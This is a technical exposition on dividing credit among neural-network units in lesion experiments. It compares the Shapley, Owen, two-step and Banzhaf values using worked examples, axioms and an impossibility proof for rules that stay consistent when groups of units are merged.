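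The Shapley and Owen values both split a pair's dividend equally, whether or not the two players belong to the same group. They first differ for a triple with two members in one group and one in another. The Shapley value gives each player a third of the triple's dividend, while the Owen value gives the lone player half and the other two a quarter each. If a network has no dividends beyond pairs, each unit gets the same credit under either rule.

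### Which axioms differ from Shapley's

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya list the five axioms that single out the Owen value, in a formulation by the economist Eyal Winter. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom are the same as for the Shapley value. Two weaker axioms take the place of symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups: two players in the same group get the same credit if restoring one always has the same effect as restoring the other.
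- Symmetry across groups: two groups get the same total credit if they have the same effect as single players in the merged game.

To make member credits add up to group credit, the Owen value gives up the requirement that interchangeable players in different groups get equal credit. In the both-units network, all three units are equally necessary, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3. With layers as groups, the Owen value gives b 1/2 and a1 and a2 1/4 each, only because b is alone in its layer.

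A unit that contributes nothing gets no credit, even in an important group. In Kamijo's three-player example, players 1 and 2 together produce 1 and player 3 never adds anything. If players 2 and 3 form a group, the Owen values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A dead neuron therefore can't gain credit from its layer or change the layer's total.

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya doubt that fairness requires additivity. They show that both additivity and the null-player axiom can be replaced by marginality, the condition that a player's credit may depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. The Owen value is the only rule that satisfies marginality, efficiency and the two symmetry axioms, so a rule that divides a layer's credit among its neurons differently must violate at least one of these four conditions. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) adds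 three further characterizations. In all of them the analyst supplies the partition, so the axioms can't determine which partition to use.

The Owen value treats groups symmetrically whatever their size, so a layer of 100 neurons has the same standing as a layer of one. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga compare it with a value by Levy and McLean in which a group's weight can be its number of members. With those weights, layer A would get 2/3 and b 1/3 in the both-units network, and every unit would again have its Shapley credit of 1/3. The merged game is the same for the either-unit network, so A would get 2/3 there too, although the Shapley credits of its units add up to only 1/3. Weighting by size therefore recovers the Shapley credits when all units are necessary, but moves further from them than the Owen value does when units duplicate one another.

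### The example networks under different partitions

Instead of grouping units by layer, an analyst could group units on the same path through the network, such as a1 and b. The table gives the credits in both example networks for every partition that forms one pair.

| Partition | Either-unit network: a1, a2, b | Both-units network: a1, a2, b |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley credit) | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
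| {a1, a2} and {b} | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| {a1, b} and {a2} | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| {a2, b} and {a1} | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

In every row with a pair, the pair's credits add up to its group credit. In the either-unit network, {a1, a2} gets 1/2 and {a1, b} gets 1, the same group credits as before. But each unit's credit depends on its group and on the groups of the other units. Unit a2 gets 1/4 when it is grouped with a1 but nothing when a1 is grouped with b, even though a2 and its connections are the same in both cases. When a1 is grouped with b, a2 either returns first, when it can't do anything without b, or returns after both of the others, when the network already works.

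For each network, the Shapley credits in the first row are the averages of the Owen values in the last three rows. For a1 in the either-unit network, for example, (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. The three partitions together treat the units alike, so choosing a partition at random and then one of its permitted orders at random makes all six orders equally likely. In larger networks, the Owen value also averages to the Shapley credit if the analyst keeps the group sizes fixed and assigns units to groups at random.

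The row for layers is the same for both networks. The Shapley credit of b was 2/3 when the units of layer A could replace each other and 1/3 when both were necessary. The Owen value with layers as groups does not distinguish these cases. It gives layer A its credit from the merged game, which is 1/2 for both networks, and a1 and a2 split that credit equally because they have equal effects.

This happens in a layer of any size if its units are interchangeable. If the layer has 100 units and b is the only other player, each unit's Owen value is 1/200, whether one intact unit is enough or all 100 are necessary. Each unit's Shapley value would be 1/10,100 in the first case and 1/101 in the second.

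The Owen value can still give unequal members different credit. Suppose layer A has three units, and the network needs b, a1 and at least one of a2 and a3. With layers as groups, b gets 1/2, a1 gets 1/3, and a2 and a3 get 1/12 each. Unit a1 gets four times as much credit as a2 or a3, which can replace each other. The credits can't show how equal members of a group depend on one another.

An analyst can recover this by recomputing the Owen values with one unit permanently switched off. Removing a2 raises the value of a1 from 1/4 to 1/2 in the either-unit network and lowers it from 1/4 to 0 in the both-units network. Removing a1 instead would change the value of a2 by the same amount, because the Owen value has a property called *balanced contributions*. For any two members of a group, removing either one changes the other's credit by the same amount.

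### Neurons inside heads inside layers

A language model has more than two levels, since neurons or channels belong to heads, and heads belong to layers. Winter's *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* extends the Owen value to a sequence of partitions, each of which combines groups of the one before, as Owen had already suggested. The permitted orders are those in which every group at every level stays together. Neurons of the same head must therefore return consecutively, and so must heads of the same layer.

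*An axiomatic and non-cooperative approach to the multi-step Shapley value* (Li, Zheng and Li, 2021) illustrates the structure with six players. If we treat the players as neurons in a network, neurons 1 and 2 form one head, 3 and 4 a second, and 5 and 6 a third. The first two heads make up layer A, and the third is the only head in layer B. Of the 720 orders of the six neurons, 32 keep the neurons of each head together and the neurons of each layer together.

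Suppose the network works only if all six neurons are intact. The two layers get 1/2 each. Layer A's two heads split its half, getting 1/4 each, and the two neurons in each head split that, getting 1/8 each. Neurons 5 and 6 get 1/4 each because their head is the only one in layer B. The Shapley value would give all six neurons 1/6 each.

*Implementation of the Levels Structure Value* (Vidal-Puga, 2002) gives the general result that members' credits add up to the credit their group gets as one player. The credits of head 1's neurons add up to 1/4, which is the head's credit when heads are the players *and the layers still restrict the orders*. If the heads were players without the grouping into layers, each of the three would get 1/3. The totals equal ordinary Shapley credits from a merged game only at the top level, here the layers. Adding a level above the heads therefore changes the credit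 of every head and neuron in this network, even though the division into heads stays the same.

The dividend formula extends in the same way. Besner (2020), in *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions*, states it as a product of fractions. The formula splits each dividend d(T) equally among the layers that have a neuron in T. Each layer splits its share equally among its heads that have a neuron in T, and each head splits its share equally among its neurons in T.

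### What a hierarchy saves and what it leaves out

Grouping reduces the number of experiments. Without groups, each of twelve units has 2^11 = 2,048 marginal contributions. If the units form three groups of four, then for any one unit, only the two other groups and the three other members of its own group can be on or off separately, so it has 2^2 × 2^3 = 32 marginal contributions. Computing credit for all twelve units then requires measuring 176 different lesion patterns instead of 4,096. If each group of four consists of two pairs, a unit has two other groups, one other pair and one partner, which leaves 2^4 = 16 marginal contributions per unit and 128 patterns in total.

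Besner proves that no method can compute the Shapley value of every game in time polynomial in the number of players. A change in the worth of a single set changes the credit of all its members, so the calculation has to use every set. He estimates that a 3.4 GHz processor would need about 92 hours just to count through the 2^50 sets of 50 players, and that a processor a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more players in the same time.

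With several levels, the number of necessary sets grows polynomially as long as every group contains at least two smaller parts and no group contains more than a fixed number of them. That maximum group size appears in the exponent of Besner's bound, so in practice it has to be small. Grouping Mixtral's 256 experts into 32 layers of eight would still leave each expert with 2^31 × 2^7 = 2^38 marginal contributions, or about 275 billion. If the analyst also paired neighbouring layers, then pairs of layers and so on, and divided each layer's experts into halves and quarters, each expert would have only eight neighbours across all levels. Exact credits for all 256 experts would then take 43,692 lesion patterns. Dixit and colleagues measured about 256,000 patterns when they sampled 1,000 orders of the same experts.

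These exact credits would depend on the tree used to group the layers. Mixtral's layers are real parts of the model, but the tree pairs neighbouring layers only to shorten the calculation, and different pairs would give different credits.

The lesion patterns that the calculation skips can also matter. Besner notes that the sets it doesn't need can have any worth without changing a player's credit. With layers as groups, the calculation partly lesions at most one layer at a time and keeps the others completely on or completely off, so it never runs a circuit of one unit in each of two layers by itself.

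For example, suppose layer A has units a1 and a2, layer B has b1 and b2, and the network works if any three units are intact. By symmetry, each unit has a Shapley credit of 1/4. Now suppose the network also works when only a1 and b1 are intact. Their Shapley credits rise to 1/3, and those of a2 and b2 fall to 1/6. The Owen values with layers as groups stay at 1/4 for all four units, because no permitted order leaves just a1 and b1 intact. If the analyst instead groups a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, the Owen values become 1/2 for a1 and b1 and 0 for the other two. The Owen values therefore reflect the circuit formed by a1 and b1 only under the second grouping.

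When exact calculation is impractical, the analyst can sample permitted orders at random. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* saves some work by drawing combinations of complete groups once and reusing them for every player. Sampling permitted orders takes as many measurements per order as ordinary Shapley sampling, but it also gives the group credits. If the experts of each Mixtral layer were restored consecutively, the 32 measurements made as each layer became complete would be exactly those of the game between layers. A run of 1,000 such orders would take about as long as the run by Dixit and colleagues and give credits for both experts and layers.

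### Where researchers have used it

Most machine learning applications of the Owen value divide up a prediction or a dataset. An early one, *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019), measures how much each contributor of training data adds to a model's decisions. The players are training examples, grouped by contributor, and a contributor's value is the sum of the Owen values of its examples. By symmetry within groups, examples from the same contributor have equal values if they share a label and a position in the model's partition of the data, so only one value needs to be computed for each such class.

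The Python library SHAP has a "partition explainer" that computes Owen values from the top of a tree of input features down to single features. Published research was slower to cover nested groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, described Owen's restricted orders and noted that games with nested groups had not yet received attention in the field. *ShapBPT* (2026) still found no published formulation of the hierarchical method and gave a recursive one. In its example, six players form the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, and player 1 has eight marginal contributions instead of the 32 it would have without groups.

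ShapBPT assigns credit to regions of an image, using binary trees of regions that follow the image's content. The ShapBPT paper calls the result the "Owen approximation of Shapley values". This name can mislead, because the Owen and Shapley values are averages over different orders, and more computing time would not bring them closer. In the either-unit network, for example, the exact Owen value of a1 with layers as groups is 1/4, while its Shapley credit is 1/6. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also extends the Owen value to several levels of an image, from meaningful regions down to pixels, and uses the tree to avoid unnecessary evaluations.

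Sometimes the problem itself defines the groups. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) studies models that predict from a sequence of events in a changing network. Each event has several features, and their Owen values add up to the event's Shapley value, though the paper notes that the two sets of credits still belong to different games. *Agents that Matter* (2026) scores the agents in a multi-agent AI system. Its methods include the ordinary Shapley value, removing one agent at a time, and the Owen value for agents that belong to preset teams.

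*What Moved the Alarm Score?* computes all Owen values for d nodes in time that grows as d^4. The general formula sums over all 2^(d − 1) sets of other nodes, so a speedup this large depends on the special form of the score, which an arbitrary lesion game lacks.

Applications of the Owen value to the internal parts of a trained network are hard to find. Saurez and colleagues come close with their credits for the query, key and value channels of an attention head. But they test the channels only within that head, whereas an Owen value would average each channel's effect over all combinations of intact and lesioned other heads. The two methods would agree if the head's channels contributed in the same proportions whatever the rest of the model was doing. The backup heads in GPT-2-small give reason to doubt this.

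Owen values for the Mixtral experts would help to interpret the low layer averages that Dixit and colleagues reported, which may be low because some experts duplicate others. Suppose any one of a layer's eight experts is enough, and the rest of the model is one other necessary player. Each expert then has a Shapley credit of 1/72 but an Owen value of 1/16 with layers as groups, so the layer would no longer look unimportant. If all eight experts were necessary, each would have a Shapley credit of 1/9, but its Owen value would still be 1/16.

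Someone who wants to delete experts therefore can't rely on the Owen values alone, because deleting one expert does no harm in the first case and breaks the model in the second. They could tell the cases apart from the sampled orders, though. Whenever the layer's experts are restored after the rest of the model, performance recovers as soon as one expert is back in the first case, but only when all eight are back in the second.

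## How does the two-step Shapley value differ from the Owen value?

The two-step Shapley value, like the Owen value, gives each group its credit from the merged game, but it shares that credit among the members differently. Kamijo proposed it because earlier rules for games with groups, including Owen's, give nothing to a member who contributes nothing. He argued that real groups are often more generous and work partly as systems of mutual aid. For a member i of group G, his formula is

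TS(i) = φ(i in G alone) + [group credit of G − v(G)] / |G|.

Here φ(i in G alone) is i's Shapley credit in the *subgame* of G, which contains only sets of G's members. In a lesion experiment, this means everything outside G stays off. |G| is the number of members in G.

Suppose a layer G has four units, a group credit of 0.5 and a worth v(G) of 0.2 when it runs alone. Each unit first gets its subgame credit, which is its Shapley credit with the rest of the network off. By efficiency, these credits add up to v(G). The other 0.3 is the *surplus*, which comes from the layer's interactions with other layers. It is split equally, so each unit gets another 0.075, and the units' total credits add up to the group credit.

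### What an incomplete group is worth

Both rules can be written as the Shapley value of a game inside the group, and *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* treats them as two cases of one general procedure. In both inner games, the complete group is worth its group credit, but the games assign different values to an incomplete set S of members. In Owen's inner game, S is worth the credit the group would get in the merged game if its other members were off, so the rest of the network still takes part. In the two-step inner game, S is worth v(S), its value with everything else off.

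The two rules give the same credits when the groups are the layers of the example networks. No set of units from one layer can work alone, so both rules give a1 and a2 1/4 each and b 1/2. The rules differ when the groups in the either-unit network are the path {a1, b} and the backup {a2}. The path can produce the full output by itself, so its group credit is 1 and that of a2 is 0.

| Intact members of {a1, b} | Worth in Owen's inner game | Worth in the two-step inner game |
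|---|---|---|
| a1 only | 0 | 0 |
| b only | 1/2 | 0 |
| a1 and b | 1 | 1 |

In Owen's game, b without a1 is worth 1/2 because it can still work with a2. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for a1 and 3/4 for b. The two-step values are 1/2 for a1, 0 for a2 and 1/2 for b. The network still works without a1 but not without b, yet the two-step value gives them equal credit because they are compared only with a2 off.

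Dividends show the same difference in general. When T has members in several groups, the Owen value divides each group's share of d(T) among the group's members in T, while the two-step value divides it among all the group's members:

TS(i) is the sum of d(T)/|T| over sets T inside G that contain i, plus the sum of d(T)/(q(T) × |G|) over sets T with members in G and in at least one other group.

As before, q(T) is the number of groups with a member in T. The two-step Shapley value can give a unit credit from a dividend that the unit has no part in producing, even in a network with no dividends for sets larger than pairs. In such a network, the Owen value always equals the Shapley credit.

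Kamijo also describes the rule in terms of orders of restoration. As with the Owen value, groups return one at a time. Each member gets the change it would bring if its group were alone in the network, and the last member of the group to return also gets the group's whole surplus in that order. Each member of a group is last equally often, so on average they get equal shares of the surplus.

### The axioms that separate the two rules

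Both rules satisfy efficiency, additivity and symmetry across groups. Kamijo replaces Owen's other two axioms with the following:

- Coalitional Null Player: a player whose restoration never changes the performance gets no credit if its group always adds exactly v(G), whichever other groups are intact.
- Internal Equity: two members of a group get equal credit if restoring one always has the same effect as restoring the other while everything outside the group is off.

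Coalitional Null Player is weaker than the ordinary null-player axiom, because it allows a useless member to get credit whenever its group gains from working with other groups. Internal Equity is stronger than Owen's symmetry within groups, because it also requires equal credit for two units in a group that behave alike when the rest of the network is off but differently when it is on. Kamijo proves that the two-step value is the only rule that satisfies his five axioms.

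His three-player example, in which players 1 and 2 together produce 1 and the null player 3 shares a group with player 2, shows both changes. The group {2, 3} has a group credit of 1/2 but is worth nothing alone. The Owen value gives the whole 1/2 to player 2, while the two-step value gives players 2 and 3 1/4 each. Player 1 gets 1/2 under both rules. Internal Equity requires equal credit for players 2 and 3 because neither can produce anything without player 1.

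Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, support the two-step value with an axiom they call *population solidarity within unions*. It requires that when a player outside a group leaves the game, the credits of all the group's members change by the same amount. The two-step value satisfies this axiom because a change outside the group can affect only the surplus, which the members share equally.

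Unlike the two-step Shapley value, the Owen value can change how a group's members split their total when a new player arrives outside the group, even if the total stays the same. One paper shows this with a market for gloves, in which a set of players is worth the number of pairs it can make from its left and right gloves. In one version, player 1 has 0.9 left gloves, player 2 has 0.9 right gloves, player 3 has 0.1 of each, and players 1 and 2 form a group. Their Owen values are 0.45 each. Then player 4 arrives with 0.1 left gloves and forms a group of its own. Player 4 gets nothing, and players 1 and 2 still get 0.9 in total, but player 1's value falls to 0.425 and player 2's rises to 0.475, because player 4's left gloves make player 1 easier to replace.

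In the either-unit network, a2 corresponds to player 4. If a2 is permanently off, a1 and b get 1/2 each under both rules. Turning a2 on as a separate group moves 1/4 of the credit from a1 to b under the Owen value and changes nothing under the two-step value. Solidarity may be a good principle for people who have agreed to share their gains and losses, and Calvo and Gutiérrez compare the members of a group to a married couple. But someone measuring the parts of a network would usually want to know that a1 has a backup, which the two-step value does not show.

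Calvo and Gutiérrez also show that the two rules differ in one axiom. Both rules are efficient, and both give every player its Shapley credit when all players are in one group or each is in its own. Under both, removing either of two groups changes the other's total credit by the same amount. The Owen value also satisfies balanced contributions inside each group, meaning that removing either of two members changes the other's credit by the same amount. The two-step value satisfies population solidarity instead. In the path {a1, b}, removing b lowers a1's two-step credit from 1/2 to 0, but removing a1 leaves b's credit at 1/2. Under the Owen value, each removal lowers the other unit's credit by 1/4.

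### Credit for a part that does nothing

Dixit and colleagues include the null-player axiom among the four conditions that justify their Shapley credits for neural units. The two-step value does not satisfy it. Suppose layer A has 100 neurons, of which one works and 99 are dead, and the network needs both the working neuron and b. The layer's group credit is 1/2. The Owen value gives all of it to the working neuron, while the two-step value gives each of the 100 neurons 1/200. The two-step value would also give each neuron 1/200 if any one of them were enough, or if all 100 were necessary.

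The credit of a working unit also depends on how many useless units share its group. Calvo and Gutiérrez point out that when a group with a positive surplus expels a null player, its remaining members gain. In the example, putting one dead neuron in a group of its own raises the credit of every other neuron in the layer from 1/200 to 1/198. Putting every dead neuron in its own group raises the working neuron's credit from 1/200 to 1/2, although the network is unchanged.

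The surplus can also be negative, in which case a dead unit gets negative credit. Kamijo notes that the surplus is never negative if two separate sets of players together always achieve at least the sum of what each achieves alone. Networks with duplicate parts violate this condition. Suppose a network works if either unit a or unit c is intact, and a shares a group with a dead unit. The group is worth 1 alone but has a group credit of only 1/2, because c can do the same job. The surplus of −1/2 is shared equally, so a gets 3/4 and the dead unit gets −1/4. Someone who read −1/4 as the dead unit's contribution would wrongly conclude that it harms the network.

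Another of Kamijo's results helps explain why a useless part gets credit. The two-step value equals the weighted Shapley value of a modified game, in which a group can work with other groups only if all its members are present, and an incomplete group contributes only what its present members can achieve on their own. In a weighted Shapley value, players with larger weights get larger shares of each dividend. Here, each player's weight is 1 divided by the size of its group.

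For a network, this would mean that lesioning any neuron disconnects its whole layer from the other layers. Even a dead neuron would then be essential, because lesioning it would cut off the working neurons in its layer. Lesioning a neuron in a real network doesn't disconnect its layer. In the three-player example, all three players are necessary in the altered game, so their weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 lead to credits of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

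### Does a layer do anything alone?

The two-step value distinguishes between the members of a group only by what they do with the rest of the network off. If no set of neurons in a layer achieves anything in that condition, the two-step value divides the layer's group credit equally among its neurons. Kamijo discusses this equal division as a separate rule, which does not depend on what the individual members do.

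If a digit classifier has two hidden layers and no skip connections, turning off one layer makes it give the same answer for every image. Its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each digit is then at chance, no matter which neurons in the other layer are intact. All neurons in a layer therefore get the same two-step value.

Language models have skip connections, so a layer that runs alone still receives the input and can affect the output. Direct measurements of single layers running alone are hard to find, but lesion results suggest that they would achieve very little. Zhang and colleagues found that lesioning any one of three early modules in the smaller Llama 3 model often reduced accuracy to random guessing. Two of these modules are in the first layer and the third is in the second, so any layer that runs alone lacks at least one of them. It should therefore perform at chance on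 the tasks where losing that module reduced accuracy to chance, unless switching off more of the model somehow repairs the damage. The evidence for Mixtral is weaker because its accuracy usually stayed above chance after one such lesion, but a layer running alone would lack the other 31 layers.

If each Mixtral layer performs at chance on its own, the two-step value would give equal credit to all eight experts in an early layer, although Dixit and colleagues found that one of them was dominant and that lesioning the other seven did no significant harm.

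Measured two-step values might still differ between experts, but the differences could be noise. On a 30-question test, one lucky answer raises a set's measured worth by more than three percentage points. If every set of experts inside a layer performs at chance, such luck would be the only source of differences between the layer's experts.

A few of a model's components can be enough to preserve its prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) keeps a chosen set of components at one position in a text, zeroes every other feed-forward unit and attention channel at that position, and checks whether the model still predicts the same token. Eight of the model's 46,080 components were typically enough. This figure excludes 12% of predictions, a share the paper treats as a floor because zeroing the other components also removes the competition from other tokens.

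But these components were selected from the whole model to reproduce a particular prediction, and the lesions affected only one position. A layer is a much less favourable group because it was not selected for being sufficient, so the result is compatible with layers achieving almost nothing alone. The result suggests that the two-step value may be more informative for groups that cut across layers.

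Before computing any two-step values, an analyst can check whether each layer performs above chance on its own. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein sequence model, uses a similar test: it zeroes all components except a chosen subset and checks whether that subset reproduces the behaviour of interest. Testing each layer of a 32-layer model this way would take 33 measurements, including one with everything off. If all the layers perform at chance, the two-step values will almost certainly be equal shares of each layer's credit. If some don't, subsets of their units are worth measuring.

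### When equal sharing is reasonable

Equal shares are accurate if the members of a group contribute equally in combination with the rest of the network, as they do in both example networks when the groups are layers. Equal shares are also accurate if every dividend that a group shares with units outside it involves all of the group's members, because the Owen value then divides the group's share equally too.

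Experiments on attention heads show why one can't take this for granted. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) took models with 12 or 16 heads per layer, kept only the best head in one layer at a time, and left the rest of the model intact. One head was enough for most layers. In a translation model, keeping only a head chosen on separate validation data made no statistically significant difference for half the layers. But cutting the last layer of attention between the encoder and decoder to one head lowered the model's BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100, by at least 13.5 points.

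If any head in a layer could do the whole job alone, equal credit would be right. If the best head does all the work and the other 15 do nothing, equal credit would give it only a sixteenth of what it deserves. Testing only the best head can't distinguish these cases. Doing so would require keeping each of the other heads in turn as the layer's only head, with the rest of the model intact, which the two-step value never does.

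The rule is easier to defend when a group does most of its work without outside help. The circuit for completing names in GPT-2-small kept 87% of the model's margin with everything else lesioned. Suppose the circuit and the rest of the model are the two groups, and the rest alone is worth nothing. The circuit's group credit is then (0.87 + 1)/2 = 0.935, a surplus of only 0.065 over its worth alone. Each of its 26 heads would get 0.0025 of that surplus, so almost all the credit would depend on what the heads do inside the circuit. A dead head included by mistake would also get about 0.0025, which is a small error. But if the rest of the model could also complete names, the surplus could be large and negative.

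Input features often meet this condition better than layers do. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* considers the Owen and two-step values as ways to explain predictions, with features as the players. A group of features can have substantial worth alone, because the model stays intact and knowing only a few features usually gives some information about the prediction. An argument for using the two-step value on features therefore doesn't automatically apply to the layers of a network.

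The two-step value also needs fewer measurements. For twelve units in three groups of four, it takes 50 lesion patterns (eight for the merged game and 14 more for the incomplete sets in each group), while the Owen value takes 176. The two-step value omits the 126 patterns in which part of one group is intact together with at least one complete group. In a network, these are the most useful measurements because they show what individual units do while other layers are working.

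### More levels and other ways of sharing

Li and colleagues extend the rule to several levels and call it the *multi-step Shapley value*. For a neuron i in head H of layer L, their formula becomes

MS(i) = φ(i in H alone) + [φ(H in L alone) − v(H)] / (neurons in H) + [group credit of L − v(L)] / (neurons in H × heads in L).

A neuron gets its Shapley credit inside its head, an equal share of what the head gains from being combined with the other heads in its layer, and a share of what the layer gains from being combined with other layers. This last gain is split equally among the layer's heads, and each head's part is split equally among its neurons. At every level, the credits of a group's neurons add up to the group's multi-step value when the group is treated as one player in the same hierarchy.

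The multi-step value gives credit to useless parts at every level. In the earlier six-neuron network, layer A has two heads, layer B has one, and each head has two neurons. Suppose that both neurons in one of layer A's heads are dead and the network needs all of the other four. The multi-step value gives 1/8 to each neuron in layer A and 1/4 to each in layer B, so the dead head gets as much credit as the working head in layer A. The Owen value for several levels gives the dead neurons nothing and the other four 1/4 each.

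Li and colleagues also design a bidding procedure that leads strategic players to these credits, provided that separate sets of players never lose by combining. This justifies the rule for people who bargain over a payment, but the justification doesn't apply to neurons, which don't make or reject offers.

The *Shapley-solidarity value* is a compromise between the two rules. It keeps Owen's inner game, in which the rest of the network takes part, but changes how the members divide the result. The ordinary Shapley formula uses the amount a set's worth would fall if one particular member left. The solidarity version uses the average of these losses over all members of the set, so weaker members get part of what stronger ones contribute.

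In Kamijo's three-player example, player 2 alone is worth 1/2 in Owen's inner game, player 3 alone is worth 0, and the pair is worth 1/2. Removing player 2 lowers the pair's worth by 1/2 and removing player 3 doesn't change it, so the average loss is 1/4. The Shapley-solidarity value gives each player half of its worth alone plus half of this average, which comes to 3/8 for player 2 and 1/8 for player 3. Player 3 is a null part but still gets credit, though less than the 1/4 it gets from the two-step value.

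The same averaging can also replace the Shapley formula in the subgame of the two-step value, which changes only how the members divide v(G). If a layer and all its subsets are worth nothing alone, every neuron still gets just an equal share of the surplus.

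## Can any rule give the same credit at every grain?

The either-unit and both-units networks become the same game when the two units of layer A merge, but those units' credits sum to 1/3 in one network and 2/3 in the other. The merged game consists of four worths (nothing intact, A alone, b alone, both), which are the same for both networks. Any rule that uses only these worths, whether Shapley or another formula, must therefore give layer A the same credit in both networks, and that credit can't equal both sums. A rule can give the same credit at both grains only if it also gives the units of A the same total in both networks when they are separate players.

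The Owen value does this, but it takes the partition as a second input, and a2's credit changes when the partition changes. A rule that uses only the worths and works for every group an analyst might form is harder to find. A rule is *neutral* if a group's credit as one player always equals the sum of its members' credits as separate players.

Even within one network, merging different groups leads to conflicting requirements for such a rule. Suppose the rule is efficient, gives null players nothing and treats equal players equally. In the either-unit network, b and a1 together produce the full output, so if they merge, a2 becomes a null player and the merged player gets 1. A neutral rule must therefore give b and a1 a total of 1 when they are separate, leaving 0 for a2. Merging b with a2 similarly shows that a1 gets 0. But if a1 and a2 merge into A, then A and b are equally necessary and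 get 1/2 each, so the credits of a1 and a2 must add up to 1/2, which contradicts each being 0.

### Knudsen and Østerdal's proof

Knudsen and Østerdal have a stronger result that doesn't need the null-player axiom. They call a rule *merging-proof* if merging a group into one player never increases the group's credit, and *splitting-proof* if merging never decreases it. A neutral rule is both. A rule is *anonymous* if credits depend on the worths and not on the players' names. They prove in Proposition 1 that no efficient, anonymous rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof.

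The proof assumes that a neutral rule exists and starts from a game with three players. Players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each alone and 4 together. Player 3 always adds 2, so player 3 alone is worth 2, either pair that includes player 3 is worth 3, and all three players are worth 6.

Merging players 1 and 2 gives a two-player game in which the merged player is worth 4, player 3 is worth 2, and both together are worth 6. In a different game, three identical players each add 2 whatever the others do. Efficiency and anonymity give each of them 2. Merging two of them produces the same two-player game, so neutrality gives the merged player 4. Neutrality then requires players 1 and 2 to get 4 in total in the original game. They have the same effects, so player 1 gets 2.

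If we instead merge players 2 and 3, the merged player is worth 3, player 1 is worth 1, and both together are worth 6. This two-player game also arises from a game with four identical players, in which any one, two or three players are worth 1, 2 or 3 respectively, and all four are worth 6. Each of the four gets 1.5, so three of them merged must get 4.5, and the fourth keeps 1.5. Player 1 must therefore get 1.5 in the original game.

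| Players who merge in the original game | Worths of merged player, other player, both | Game of identical players that merges into the same one | Credit that player 1 must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4, 2, 6 | Three players, each always adding 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3, 1, 6 | Four players, worth 1, 2, 3 and 6 together | 1.5 |

No such rule exists, because it would have to give player 1 both 2 and 1.5. Each half of the proof uses the fact that two different games can merge into one.

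The Shapley value gives each of the three players in the original game a credit of 2, and both mergers leave the totals unchanged because only single players and one pair have nonzero dividends. The Shapley value breaks neutrality in the game with four identical players, where three players get 4.5 in total when separate but 4 when merged into one. Another rule might break neutrality in a different game, but every efficient, anonymous rule breaks it in at least one of these games.

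All the games in the proof are monotonic, meaning that restoring a player never lowers the worth, and convex. The impossibility therefore remains even if we consider only networks in which no part does harm or duplicates another.

### Rules that err in one direction

An analyst might settle for a rule whose error always has a known sign. Equal division, which gives each of n players 1/n of the total, is merging-proof because two players who merge get one share instead of two. But it ignores what the players do, so Knudsen and Østerdal also look for merging-proof rules that respect the *core*. A division is in the core if every set of players gets at least the worth it can produce alone.

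The either-unit network is the game used to show that an anonymous core rule can't be merging-proof in general. Unit b and either unit of A together produce everything, so both of these pairs must get 1. The only division in the core therefore gives 1 to b and 0 to each of a1 and a2. If a1 and a2 merge, anonymity gives the merged unit 1/2, so they gain by merging.

For convex games, Knudsen and Østerdal find one core rule that is merging-proof and another that is splitting-proof. The merging-proof rule is the Dutta-Ray solution, the most equal division in the core. In the both-units network, it gives each unit 1/3, and merging lowers A's total from 2/3 to 1/2. The splitting-proof rule restores the players in order of their single-lesion scores, lowest first, and averages over the orders of players with equal scores. They prove that merging never lowers a group's credit under this rule if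 the game is convex and every player is worth something alone. The units of the both-units network are worth nothing alone, and A does lose credit by merging there, because the three units have equal scores and the rule therefore gives the Shapley credits.

Neither guarantee covers a network with duplicate parts, because such a network isn't convex. And no additive rule could offer a one-sided guarantee for all games. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proves that if an additive rule never lowers the combined credit of two players who merge, then merging never changes their combined credit. For example, measuring a network by its error rate instead of its accuracy reverses the sign of every worth, and therefore of every credit under an additive rule. A merger that raised a pair's credit for accuracy would then lower its credit for errors.

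### Giving up the total: the Banzhaf value

The *Banzhaf value* averages a player's marginal contributions over all sets of other players and gives every set the same weight:

Ba(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × the sum of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S that don't contain i.

Banzhaf proposed the Banzhaf value for voting games in 1965. Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) characterised it using *2-efficiency*, the condition that when two players merge, the merged player's credit equals the sum of their separate credits.

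In the either-unit network, a1 makes a difference only if b is intact and a2 is off, which is one of four equally weighted cases, so its credit is 1/4. Unit b makes a difference in the three cases where at least one of a1 and a2 is intact, so its credit is 3/4. In the both-units network, each unit makes a difference only if the other two are intact.

| Network | a1 | a2 | b | a1 + a2 | A as one player | All three units |
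|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-unit | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| Both-units | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The credits of a1 and a2 add up to A's credit in both networks. This works for any two players i and j because each is off in half of the sets over which the other's credit is averaged. For a fixed set S of other players, the two credits add up to half of

[v(S ∪ i) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ ij) − v(S ∪ j)] + [v(S ∪ j) − v(S)] + [v(S ∪ ij) − v(S ∪ i)].

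The terms v(S ∪ i) and v(S ∪ j) cancel, which leaves v(S ∪ ij) − v(S), the marginal contribution of the merged player.

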